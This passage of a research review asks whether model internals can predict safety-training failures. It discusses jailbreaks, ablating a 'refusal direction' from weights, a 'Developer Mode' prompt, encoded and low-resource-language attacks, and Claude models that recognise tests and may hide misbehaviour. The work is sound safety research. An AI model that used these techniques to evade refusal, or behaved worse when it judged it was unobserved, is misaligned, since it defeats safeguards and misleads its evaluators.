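In the next case, researchers found the failure through behavior first. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word over and over could make it drift into unrelated text, some of it memorized from its training data. ChatGPT's training normally stops it from doing this, so the failure is at least related to failures of safety training.

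*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces the phenomenon to how models treat the first token of a text. Later tokens attend heavily to this token, which seems to help the model write fluently. In Llama 2, the first layer identifies it as the token with no others to attend to, and one or two neurons in the next layer then greatly increase its activations.

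Attention takes a weighted average over tokens. An average over many copies of one token is the same as that token alone, so the first layer represents a long run of repeats like the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a version of this for a fixed opening followed by $n$ copies of a token. As $n$ grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to its representation of that token alone. The neurons that enlarge the first token's activations then enlarge those of the repeats as well, and the output goes wrong.

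So far, this account only explains the failure after the fact. But the researchers also noticed that different attention heads in Llama 2's first layer handle different groups of tokens. A sequence of different tokens from the same group should therefore have the same effect as exact repetition, and a filter that looks for repeated words would miss it. They tried such sequences and saw the expected enlarged activations.

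This does extend the original finding, but the extension was only weakly tested. Yona and colleagues didn't measure how often the new sequences made the model's output go wrong, and the first layers of the other models they examined worked differently. Their mechanism did lead to a repair that holds the responsible neuron at its normal value. In three models, the repair changed scores on standard benchmarks by less than two points.

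### Two characters that break a line count

The clearest example is in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues text with a fixed line width. The model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit, but its input is a sequence of tokens, not individual characters or an image of the page.

The researchers found that the model keeps a running count of the characters in the current line. It represents this count as a position along a curve in about six dimensions of its activations. Some attention heads compare the count with the length of earlier lines to estimate the space left, and the model then compares that space with the length of the word it predicts will come next. When the researchers replaced the count with a different one, the model's predictions about where to break the line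 changed.

To keep count, certain heads attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues looked at what else these heads attend to in other kinds of text, and found that in listings of code changes they attend to "@@", a marker that can come between a line break and the text that follows. So putting "@@" in ordinary prose, where it means nothing, should disrupt the count.

The researchers tried this on a sentence where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. The marker disrupted the prediction, even though they had kept the line the same length. They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same place. Most had a moderate effect and usually left a line break as the most likely choice. A few pairs, mostly ones common in code, badly disrupted the prediction, and the damage correlated with how much a pair drew the counting heads' attention. The marker also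 misled the model when the researchers asked it to compare the lengths of two lines.

This meets nearly every condition for a fair forecast. The researchers derived a specific input from the model's internals, the test could have failed, and the other pairs provided a baseline. Nobody seems to have known about the error before. Li and colleagues, who complain that interpretability researchers rarely predict responses to new inputs, cite it as an exception. It counts as an advance discovery, but the mistake was harmless and found in one model, and most of the numbers come from one sentence.

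### Models that recognize a test

The closest safety example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. It behaved very well in safety tests, but it also tended to notice that it was being tested. It said things like "I think you're testing me" in about 13% of the transcripts from automated tests, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions*. Apollo Research, an outside tester, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, Fortune (2025) reported. Testers had therefore already seen the awareness in the model's outputs and suspected that it was hiding worse behavior.

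Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model, describes an attempt to check this by looking inside the model. The researchers found that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These features were active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. The researchers then suppressed them with activation steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations while the model runs. The model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. On tests where it had shown no misaligned behavior, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

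One can read this as a forecast that the model would misbehave more often in situations it classified as real. Testers already suspected this, so the forecast could at most extend their suspicion, and nobody has confirmed it. Confirming it would require testing the unmodified model in a situation it classified as real. Steering may also have unintended effects, which could account for some of the 8%.

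A controlled experiment gives some reason to trust the method. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code mainly when it was in a test. Because they knew how the model behaved outside tests, they could check whether steering made it behave the same way in tests. It did, even though they had built the steering direction from the model before this training. But a habit that researchers have just trained into a model may be easier to undo than one that emerged by itself.

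For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognized them when it said nothing, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked for this unspoken awareness with a tool that translates activations into sentences. They found signs of it in less than 1% of transcripts from real users and in 16% to 26% of those from safety tests, according to *Claude knows when you're testing it*, a blog post by jeibros. These figures could not have come from reading the outputs, but they don't show how the model would behave if it were unaware of being tested.

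Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in its April *System Card* (2026). According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, suppressing evaluation awareness made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or attempts to gain power. Across six steering conditions, more awareness generally went with more misaligned behavior, the opposite of what one would expect if awareness were simply hiding bad behavior.

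In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behavior had so far been modest. A strong internal sign of test awareness is therefore not enough to predict how much misbehavior tests miss.

### What a plain search would have found

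Someone who knows what to look for could also find nearly all of these failures without looking inside the model.

| Failure | Known before? | Search without internals | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objects that change an image's label | Only for optimized stickers | Try many patches automatically | Advance discovery |
| Written words that mislead CLIP | No | Try label names, which gave six of the nine texts | Possible advance discovery |
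| Tokens that models can't repeat | No | Test the whole vocabulary | New failure, but no prediction |
| More such tokens, flagged from weights | Yes | The same, with 50 times as many tests | Extension |
| Mixed sequences that act like repetition | Only for exact repetition | Try mixed sequences | Weakly tested extension |
| Characters that upset line breaks | No | Insert pairs of characters | Advance discovery |
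| Misbehavior hidden by test awareness | Suspected | Make the tests more realistic | Unconfirmed extension |

Carter and colleagues concede that another approach would probably find patches more systematically than their map does. A program could also have tried every pair of characters in Claude's line-breaking task, but nobody had a reason to write one. In these cases, looking inside the model was mainly useful for suggesting what to test.

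### Why the successes are not about safety training

Part of the reason is that thousands of people try to get chatbots to misbehave, so a researcher who hopes to discover a new kind of jailbreak from a model's internals has to find it before any of them do. Gurnee and colleagues had no such competition when they looked for what disrupts a line count.

Tasks like line breaking are also easier to study than refusal. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviors that a model performs consistently well, because these are more likely to have crisp mechanisms, and they prefer tasks that are common in pretraining and easy to check. Line breaking meets all these criteria. It has a clear right answer, and a program can produce endless examples at any width. Refusal comes from a later and much smaller stage of training, and people disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Even with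 line breaks, the researchers made little progress at first because they had trained probes for the wrong quantities. Knowing what to measure is even harder when the behavior is good judgment about harm.

Another difference is how far the internal part is from the output. In the last layer of InceptionV1, as in the formula for CLIP, a detector adds directly to a label's score, so a researcher can roughly read off its effect. In a chatbot, much more computation can come between recognizing a harmful request and answering it. The models Aziz and colleagues studied often recognized harmful requests in low-resource languages but complied anyway.

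In the baseball, dollar-sign and "@@" examples, researchers found a part of the model that responds to two different things in ordinary data, then put one of them where the model needed that part to respond to the other. To do the same for safety training, they would have to identify the parts that produce refusal, find out what else switches them on or off, and use this to predict which harmful requests the model will fail to refuse.

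## Do explanations of how models refuse predict failures they were not built to explain?

Researchers have identified several of the parts of a model that produce refusal. In 2024 and 2025, four groups each proposed a mechanism and used it to explain why safety training breaks down. A good explanation should also predict failures other than the ones that inspired it. If refusal depends on one part of a model, anything that disturbs that part should stop the model from refusing, including things nobody has tried yet.

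### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the simplest account of how models refuse. In each of 13 open chat models, they compared the average activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at many places in the network, and kept the difference that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing 100 other harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

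Anyone who has a model's weights can therefore remove refusal permanently by editing the direction out of them. The researchers did this for less than $5 of computing on a 70-billion-parameter model, and the edited models kept most of their other abilities. The method was new, but as the researchers point out, people already knew that fine-tuning could strip the safety training from an open model. The edit is mathematically equivalent to the ablation, so its success doesn't separately confirm the explanation. Predicting that the edit would work is the kind of forecast about an altered model that Li and colleagues found common in interpretability.

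The account implies that a jailbreak prompt should work if it lowers the activations along the refusal direction and fail if it doesn't. Arditi and colleagues checked this for one jailbreak, an optimized string of characters, on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. The string lowered the activations along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. Eight attention heads that normally attend to the request attended to the string instead. This explains the jailbreak after the fact, but one string in one model isn't enough evidence that other jailbreaks work the same way.

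Later work has complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two findings from 2025: a family of directions can control refusal, and models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the internal sign of harm remains. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but steering along them leads to a shared trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This makes forecasting harder because, if steering along many directions changes refusal, success with one doesn't show which direction a new jailbreak will move.

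### Safety in the first few words

Safety training may also have most of its effect at the very start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, explain why training might settle for this. The probability of a harmful reply $h$ to a request $x$ is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token:

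$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can bring the probability of a complete harmful reply close to zero just by making the model very unlikely to begin one. The model will then still readily finish a harmful reply that it didn't begin itself.

Two measurements support the idea that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Versions of Llama 2 and Gemma without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of harmful requests. When researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to about 2% and 1%, so a refusing opening is nearly enough to make a model without safety training look safe. On harmful replies, safety-trained models and their versions without safety training also assigned very different probabilities to the first few tokens and fairly similar ones to the rest.

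Both measurements use output probabilities, not activations. The account therefore describes how training changed the model's behavior in finer detail than ordinary testing does, but it isn't quite mechanistic. Its successes are weaker evidence for interpretability than those of the other three accounts.

If the account is right, anything that gets a model past its opening words should defeat refusal. Researchers already knew of at least four ways to do that: forced openings, optimized strings, repeated sampling at unusual settings, and fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues present their account as an explanation of these known weaknesses. They also found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. Six steps of this training raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

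Their best test was to train Llama 2 further on replies that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. If shallow training causes these failures, this deeper training should reduce all of them. The success rate of forced five-token openings fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, which isn't very surprising, since the new training examples contained openings like these. The other results are better evidence, because the examples included neither optimized strings nor unusual sampling. On the same set of requests, the success rate of optimized strings fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of unusual sampling fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

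A separate experiment kept the first five tokens from changing much during fine-tuning. After training this way on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless summaries of conversations raised the rate to 23.4%, but with the constraint it was 3.2%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) adds some support from a different training method. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models also resisted forced openings better. The account seems useful for designing repairs, though it hasn't led anyone to find a new failure.

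### Harmful features that training leaves in place

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens to harmful features when a model learns to avoid them. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium on about 6,000 pairs of examples to prefer nontoxic continuations. GPT-2 medium is a small, older model that continues text and isn't a chatbot.

Part of each layer in such a model adds the following to the activations $x$:

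$$\sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each $k_i$ is a trigger and each $v_i$ is the content that the trigger releases. The function $\sigma$ stays near zero unless $x$ matches the trigger. Some of the $v_i$ promote insults and obscenities. Training cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed these vectors. Instead, many tiny changes elsewhere shifted $x$ so that it matched the triggers less often.

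This implies that toxicity should return if the triggers become easier to set off. The researchers strengthened seven of them, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above where it started. The prediction was specific and came from the model's internals, but it was again about the effect of altering the model. Other researchers had already shown that jailbreaks and fine-tuning can undo safety training. The paper offers its mechanism as an explanation for this but doesn't identify any inputs that would push $x$ back toward the triggers. Refusal in a modern chat model may also work differently from avoiding swear words in GPT-2.

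Lee, Bai and colleagues end by asking whether one could measure how easily a model can be jailbroken "without relying on test samples", a question they leave to future work.

### Decisions made at the template

A chat model receives each message inside a fixed template, which places a few standard markers between the user's request and the reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) argues that models decide whether to refuse largely from information collected at these markers. In six models, the researchers replaced the information at the markers for a harmful request with the information from a harmless one. This made the models much more inclined to comply, while the same replacement at the words of the request had little effect. Continuing the replacement throughout the reply worked about as well as specialized jailbreaks, and better on some models.

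They also compared jailbreaks that worked on Llama 3 8B with ones that didn't. The internal sign of harm at the markers started low in both cases, then rose sharply in the middle layers when the jailbreak failed but only modestly when it worked.

The most direct implication is that interfering with the template should weaken safety, but *ChatBug* had already described a common vulnerability that chat templates introduce. Leong and colleagues warn that relying on the template may create "unseen vulnerabilities" outside the training distribution. They don't name one, so nobody can check whether the warning was right.

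The best test was again a repair. A probe built at the markers could also recognize harm in the reply, so the researchers used it to monitor replies and add the sign of harm when it was missing. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma 2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama 3 8B. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) extends the idea by inserting the markers partway through a reply. Activations at the inserted markers separate harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer, so a model already complying with a harmful request can still contain a clear sign of harm.

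| Account | What should fail | Known already? | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single refusal direction | Refusal, when an input or edit suppresses the direction | Yes | Ablation on new requests; one optimized string |
| First few tokens | Refusal, once something gets past the opening | Yes, in four forms | Repairs, including against attacks absent from the new training |
| Harmful features left in place | Avoidance, when something sets off the old triggers | Yes | Stronger triggers in one small model |
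| Chat template | Refusal, when something disturbs the markers | Yes | Replaced information at the markers; a repair |

None of the four groups used its account to discover a failure in advance, by identifying an untried kind of input and then showing that it defeats safety training. Their correct predictions mostly concern changes to the model, which helps developers build defenses but not anticipate new failures.

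### When the attack is unfamiliar

An account could still produce an extension by predicting which jailbreaks of known kinds will succeed. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether such predictions work for attack methods the forecaster hasn't seen. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, ran them on five open models, and recorded which ones succeeded. They trained probes to predict success from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They balanced the data so that half the cases were successes, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time.

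On new attempts using methods they had been trained on, the probes were over 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. The researchers then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Average accuracy on the held-out method was usually under 70%, and accuracy often fell below chance. The probes transferred better in one model, a Mistral model that the researchers describe as having no safety fine-tuning.

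Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features. If every method worked by suppressing one universal refusal signal, a probe trained on nine methods should have found that signal and detected it in the tenth. Their results fit this conclusion, but they could also have a more mundane explanation. Some methods succeed far more often than others, so a probe can do well by identifying the method and learning its success rate. That would not help it with a new method, even if all jailbreaks shared a mechanism.

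By steering the models' activations with the more flexible, nonlinear probes, however, the researchers could nearly double the rate of harmful compliance or reduce it about as well as extra safety training does. A feature can therefore cause compliance when researchers manipulate it and still predict poorly whether a new attack will work.

### One explanation for each jailbreak

If jailbreaks differ this much, each may need its own explanation, as Kumar and Ahuja (2026) argue in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They note that the general accounts conflict. Some studies find that jailbreaks work by making the model represent a request as less harmful, while another found that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. The same jailbreak may also work for requests about hacking but fail for requests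 about violence.

The LOCA method starts with a request that a model refuses and a disguised version that it answers. It looks for the single feature and token where copying the value from the refused version should do most to restore the refusal. It makes that change, recalculates, and repeats until the model's first output token matches the refusal's. When applied to early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed about six changes on average. Two earlier methods, adapted to the task, usually failed even after 20 changes.

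In one case study, a jailbreak told the model it was in a privileged "Developer Mode" and asked for help getting illegal firearms. LOCA restored refusal with two changes in a middle layer. One strengthened a feature active on harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature most active on harmless requests for code. The researchers infer that the jailbreak both hid the harm and made the request resemble ordinary programming. In an earlier layer, LOCA needed five changes. The last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which makes no sense as a way to cause refusal, and the researchers say they probably misread that feature.

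The success measure is rather lenient. A model whose first token matches may not go on to refuse, and Kumar and Ahuja list cases where the first token didn't work as a stand-in for refusal. More importantly, LOCA can only explain after the fact, since it needs a jailbreak that has already succeeded. Its explanations could still suggest predictions to test, such as that other disguises that activate the coding feature will get past refusal more often than disguises that don't.

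### A harmfulness score that pointed the wrong way

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested the assumption that if an internal safety score reliably separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, a high score means an attack is likely to succeed.

They trained their score on 2,000 prompts, half of them harmful. To compute it, they inserted a few artificial tokens at a fixed place near the start of the prompt and measured how strongly 20 attention heads attended to those tokens from the end of the prompt. The fixed place matters because disguising a prompt changes its wording and length, which could otherwise change where the measurement is taken.

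The test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals, each written in a plain and a disguised version, with five families of disguise. Llama 3.1 8B answered the prompts without the artificial tokens, and another model, Llama Guard 3, classified each answer as harmful or not.

The disguises increased the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 out of 100. The score's AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But its AUROC for separating the 27 disguised harmful prompts that succeeded from the 73 that failed was only 0.220 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343). This means that when a successful prompt was paired with a failed one, the score ranked the successful one higher about 22% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

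A filter set to block about 5% of harmless prompts stopped 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway but only 14.8% of those that would have succeeded, so 23 of those 27 got through. That is better than having no filter or blocking prompts at random. But the filter mostly blocked attacks the model would have refused, and the share of harmful answers among the disguised harmful prompts that got through was 35%, up from 27% without the filter.

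A likely reason is that the model relies on something similar to the score when it decides whether to refuse. If the model still represents a disguised request as harmful, it refuses, so the attacks that succeed are mostly the ones it represents as harmless. One would roughly expect this from Arditi and colleagues' work, since their optimized string worked by suppressing the refusal direction. Luo and colleagues, however, say their experiment can't identify the cause. They suggest that disguises may weaken the features behind the score and separately change whatever governs compliance.

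### Could one just read the score backwards?

Reversing the ranking on Llama would turn an AUROC of 0.220 into 0.780, which would be a useful forecast, but the relationship varies. For Mistral's answers to the same prompts, Mistral's own score had an AUROC of 0.470, so reversing it would hardly help. For seven stronger attack methods on Llama, the AUROC ranged from 0.19 to 0.48. Across 23 combinations of models, scores, attacks and judges, 12 had intervals entirely below chance and none had an interval entirely above it. However, the combinations share 200 goals, and the researchers estimate that they are equivalent to only about two and a half independent results.

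A reversed score would also miss the language failures that Aziz and colleagues studied, where the internal sign of harm often stays strong but the model still complies. Someone who knows only that a score tracks harmfulness can't tell whether a high value means refusal, compliance or neither.

The score could also mislead on the task it was trained for. When Luo and colleagues encoded only the harmful prompts, in Base64 for instance, the score seemed to detect them well, with AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.89. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, because the score had been detecting the encoding. A simple measure of character variety, which uses no model, did even better than the score when only the harmful prompts were encoded.

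### The information was there

Luo and colleagues then trained a new readout on the same internal features, this time using the outcomes of the attacks as labels. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on disguised harmful prompts whose goals were not in its training data. When they also held out a whole family of disguises, the AUROC was 0.875, with an interval from 0.800 to 0.939. So before the model began its response, its activations contained information about which attacks would succeed.

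Luo and colleagues also checked for the shortcut that may have affected Kirch and colleagues' probes. A baseline that used how often each family of disguise succeeds scored 0.156 lower than the readout. But the readout probably transferred better than Kirch and colleagues' probes partly because its task was easier. Both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B, but Luo and colleagues' disguises were all templates wrapped around the same goals, and they don't claim that their readout would transfer to a different type of attack. On a separate collection of more natural jailbreaks, its AUROC was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that only counted words.

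There were also only 27 successes to learn from. A second judge, Qwen3, counted 14 of them as harmful, and with its labels the researchers couldn't show that the readout did more than recognize the family of disguise. The reversal doesn't depend on the choice of judge, since the original score had an AUROC of 0.220 under both.

The result on the held-out disguises is a stronger extension to new inputs than any of the four accounts of refusal produced. But it didn't come from understanding how the model refuses. The researchers had to run the attacks and record the outcomes before they could learn what the activations meant, and the interpretation they would otherwise have used did worse than guessing.

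## Can a model's internals forecast which languages and modalities safety training will reach?

A developer who has trained a model to behave safely in English would like to know whether the training will also work in Korean, or when a user sends a picture. If a forecast came before release, the developer could add Korean examples to the training. The clearest attempt to make such a forecast from a model's internals, in 2024, dealt with toxic language rather than refusal, and later tests have only partly supported it.

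### Training in English, testing in 17 languages

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained several models on 24,576 English prompts, making each prompt's harmless continuation more likely relative to its toxic one. They tested the models on about 1,000 prompts in 17 languages, sampling 25 short continuations of each. mGPT, a small multilingual model, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of prompts before training and 3.9% afterwards. For Llama 3 8B, the rate fell from 64.2% to 20.1%.

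To find out why English examples had worked so widely, the researchers looked at key vectors, the kind of triggers that Lee, Bai and colleagues had studied in GPT-2, and value vectors, the content that each trigger releases. They trained a probe to recognize toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors that matched it best, out of 196,608 in the whole model. English prompts activated the key vectors for 36 of those 100.

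Many of these value vectors were multilingual. One raised the probability of sexual words in English, Spanish, Italian and Russian at once. Toxic prompts in many languages activated them. When the researchers turned down all 36, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had lowered the same activations in every language. On this account, the training worked in Spanish because it reduced activity in parts of the model that also process Spanish.

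The researchers had found the 36 triggers with English text alone, so the result in other languages supports the mechanism. But it is again a prediction about an altered model, and a developer can't use it to identify which languages the training will reach least.

### From the mechanism to a forecast

How strongly a trigger $k_i$ responds depends on $x \cdot k_i$, where $x$ is the model's activations. If a Korean prompt produces nearly the same $x$ as its English translation, then training that stops the English prompt from setting off the trigger should stop the Korean one as well. If the activations differ, some of the effect will be lost. Li, Yong and Bach therefore argued that transfer depends on how closely a language's representations match those of English.

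They estimated the match with bilingual sentence retrieval. This takes the model's activations for a sentence in, say, Korean and finds the English sentence with the most similar activations. It succeeds if that sentence is the translation. They did this with 200 sets of translated prompts at every layer of mGPT and averaged the accuracy. Across languages, the correlation between average accuracy and the percentage fall in toxicity was 0.73. Seven Romance and Germanic languages had the highest accuracy and the largest falls, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls.

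A correlation of 0.73 accounts for about 53% of the variance across languages. Using it to predict the fall in each language would give a typical error about a third smaller than guessing the average. With so few languages, the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9, and calculating it this way treats Spanish and Portuguese as independent cases. The correlations in three other models were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78, which is reassuring, but the related European languages again clustered at the top.

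Li, Yong and Bach don't report forecasting any language before measuring it. They saw that the training had worked better in some languages than in others, then found a quantity that varied in the same way. This makes their result a promising explanation after the fact. It could become an extension if someone applied the fitted line to new languages, but they didn't do this.

The measure is also only loosely connected to the mechanism. It compares representations of whole sentences and does not use the 36 triggers. Other researchers were already using retrieval to judge how well a model aligns its languages, so someone could have proposed the same forecast without discovering any toxic neurons.

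### Would the amount of training data do as well?

The four languages with the smallest falls were also the four with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Li, Yong and Bach point this out and suggest that less data leads to poorer alignment with English, which limits transfer. If that is right, a developer could predict transfer from the amount of pretraining text in each language, without examining the model's activations.

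*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) compared the two predictors using the same English preference data on newer models, and tested toxicity in 17 languages. A language's similarity to English had a low to moderate correlation with the reduction in toxicity for Gemma 2 9B and its base model, but not for the others. For Aya Expanse, toxicity fell less in languages more similar to English. A language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, was a better predictor. It had an absolute correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with the reduction for every model except the two Aya models, whose developers had deliberately trained them on 23 languages.

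Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the average similarity between translated sentences, so this isn't an exact replication. Retrieval tests whether a translation is more similar than the alternatives, which is harder and may be a better test. But the simple count did at least as well on most of their models, and the internal measure is worth using only if it predicts better than the count. Neither predicts very well. Dutch, for example, was among the languages that benefited most in mGPT but benefited little in the newer models, despite its closeness to English.

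Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, also point to language share and script similarity. They fine-tuned four models on neutral sentences in one language at a time and measured toxicity in seven languages. They report that training in English carried over poorly to structurally different languages such as Chinese and Hindi, and that Indo-European languages generally benefited more.

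Their detailed results fit this explanation less well. In Aya Expanse, training on Spanish lowered the average toxicity score by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, while training on English raised it by about 2, even though the two languages use the same script and English has far more text. In another model, mT5, the average score fell by between 14 and 15 points whichever language the researchers trained on. The method may be part of the problem. A forecast of where training will transfer assumes that the training works, but toxicity went up when Neplenbroek and colleagues fine-tuned models on nontoxic comments without toxic ones for contrast.

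### Why refusal transfers less well

Li, Yong and Bach knew that their result was unusual, because earlier studies had found that training models to refuse malicious requests in English carried over poorly to other languages, sometimes even to Chinese. The mechanisms may explain the difference. Toxicity training has to quiet certain neurons, and a language that hardly activates them will get little toxicity from them anyway. Refusal has to be triggered, so if a harmful request in Yoruba only weakly activates whatever triggers it, the model will comply. This is an inference from the two mechanisms, not an experimental result, but other findings fit it.

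According to *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), harmful requests in low-resource languages often don't produce the pattern in a model's safety neurons that the same requests produce in English. Amplifying those neurons doesn't help these languages much, because it strengthens a pattern that is already wrong. Aziz and colleagues found a later failure, in which models represented a request as harmful but answered it anyway.

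The choice of languages also partly explains the contrast. The toxicity scorer that Li, Yong and Bach used covers only languages with a fair amount of text, whereas the worst refusal failures are in languages with very little. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2 9B on 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The model answered 56.6% of the requests in Yoruba but no more than 7.9% in any other language. In some models, refusal seems to extend fairly reliably to well-resourced languages, although the models' safety training may have included some of those languages.

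### One refusal direction, many languages

Wang and colleagues also found that the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues had identified in English largely controls refusal in other languages. Ablating it made models answer far more harmful requests in every language tested, and directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. All these directions were nearly parallel.

If the languages share a refusal direction, it is puzzling that some are so much less safe. Wang and colleagues' answer is that harmful and harmless requests lie closer together in the activations outside English, so the model receives a weaker signal to refuse. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let $a$ be its average distance from prompts of the same kind, harmful or harmless, and $b$ its average distance from prompts of the other kind. The score is the average of

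$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

over all prompts. A score near 1 means that the two groups are cleanly separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

If poor separation causes the failures, the scores should rank the languages by safety. Each cell below gives the separation score, followed by the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
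|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496; 1.9% | 0.389; 9.6% | 0.306; 0.4% |
| German | 0.218; 3.5% | 0.241; 13.5% | 0.288; 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227; 11.9% | 0.196; 14.9% | 0.283; 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241; 10.0% | 0.214; 21.0% | 0.276; 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317; 82.9% | 0.288; 74.0% | 0.230; 56.6% |

In Gemma, the ranking is perfect. In the other two models, Yoruba has the second-best separation and by far the worst behavior. A developer who had relied on the score for Llama would have worried more about German than about Yoruba. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster, which raises the score even though those prompts lie close to the harmless ones. They used the geometry to explain answers they had already measured, and in two of the three models this after-the-fact explanation doesn't fit Yoruba, the worst case.

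*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) applied the same methods to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in a larger Qwen model, with English and Yoruba for comparison. The resource class in the table comes from a 2020 survey that graded languages from 0 to 5 by the data available for them.

| Language | Resource class | Separation | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
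| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% |

Here the separation score gets everything right except the order of Bashkir and Tajik. This is closer to an extension, because Wang and colleagues had proposed the link before anyone measured these three languages. But Ivanova tested behavior first and made no forecast, and resource class does just as well without examining the model's internals. Resource class is imperfect too, since Llama 3.1 answered 25.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, which has plenty of text, and only 10.0% in Thai. Meta instruction-tuned that model in eight languages, including Thai, so a developer's records of its training data might be a better basis for forecasts than either measure.

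Ivanova's results also show how easily an internal measure can fail to capture what it is meant to measure. The Bashkir refusal direction is almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where the English direction works best, but the two are much better aligned several layers later. Even so, ablating the Bashkir direction didn't weaken refusal in Bashkir. The model answered 72% of harmful Bashkir requests after the ablation, down from 88% before it.

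*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) offers a more exact condition for transfer. Suppose safety training in English takes a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient $g_E$, the direction in which the English safety error grows fastest. If $g_X$ is the same gradient for another language, the error in that language changes by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_E \cdot g_X$$

The two languages can therefore use the same parts of the model without sharing the benefit, because the English training also has to change those parts in a direction that helps the other language. Whether it does is probably a better candidate predictor than general similarity, but computing $g_X$ requires safety examples in that language, and a developer who has those can also test the trained model directly.

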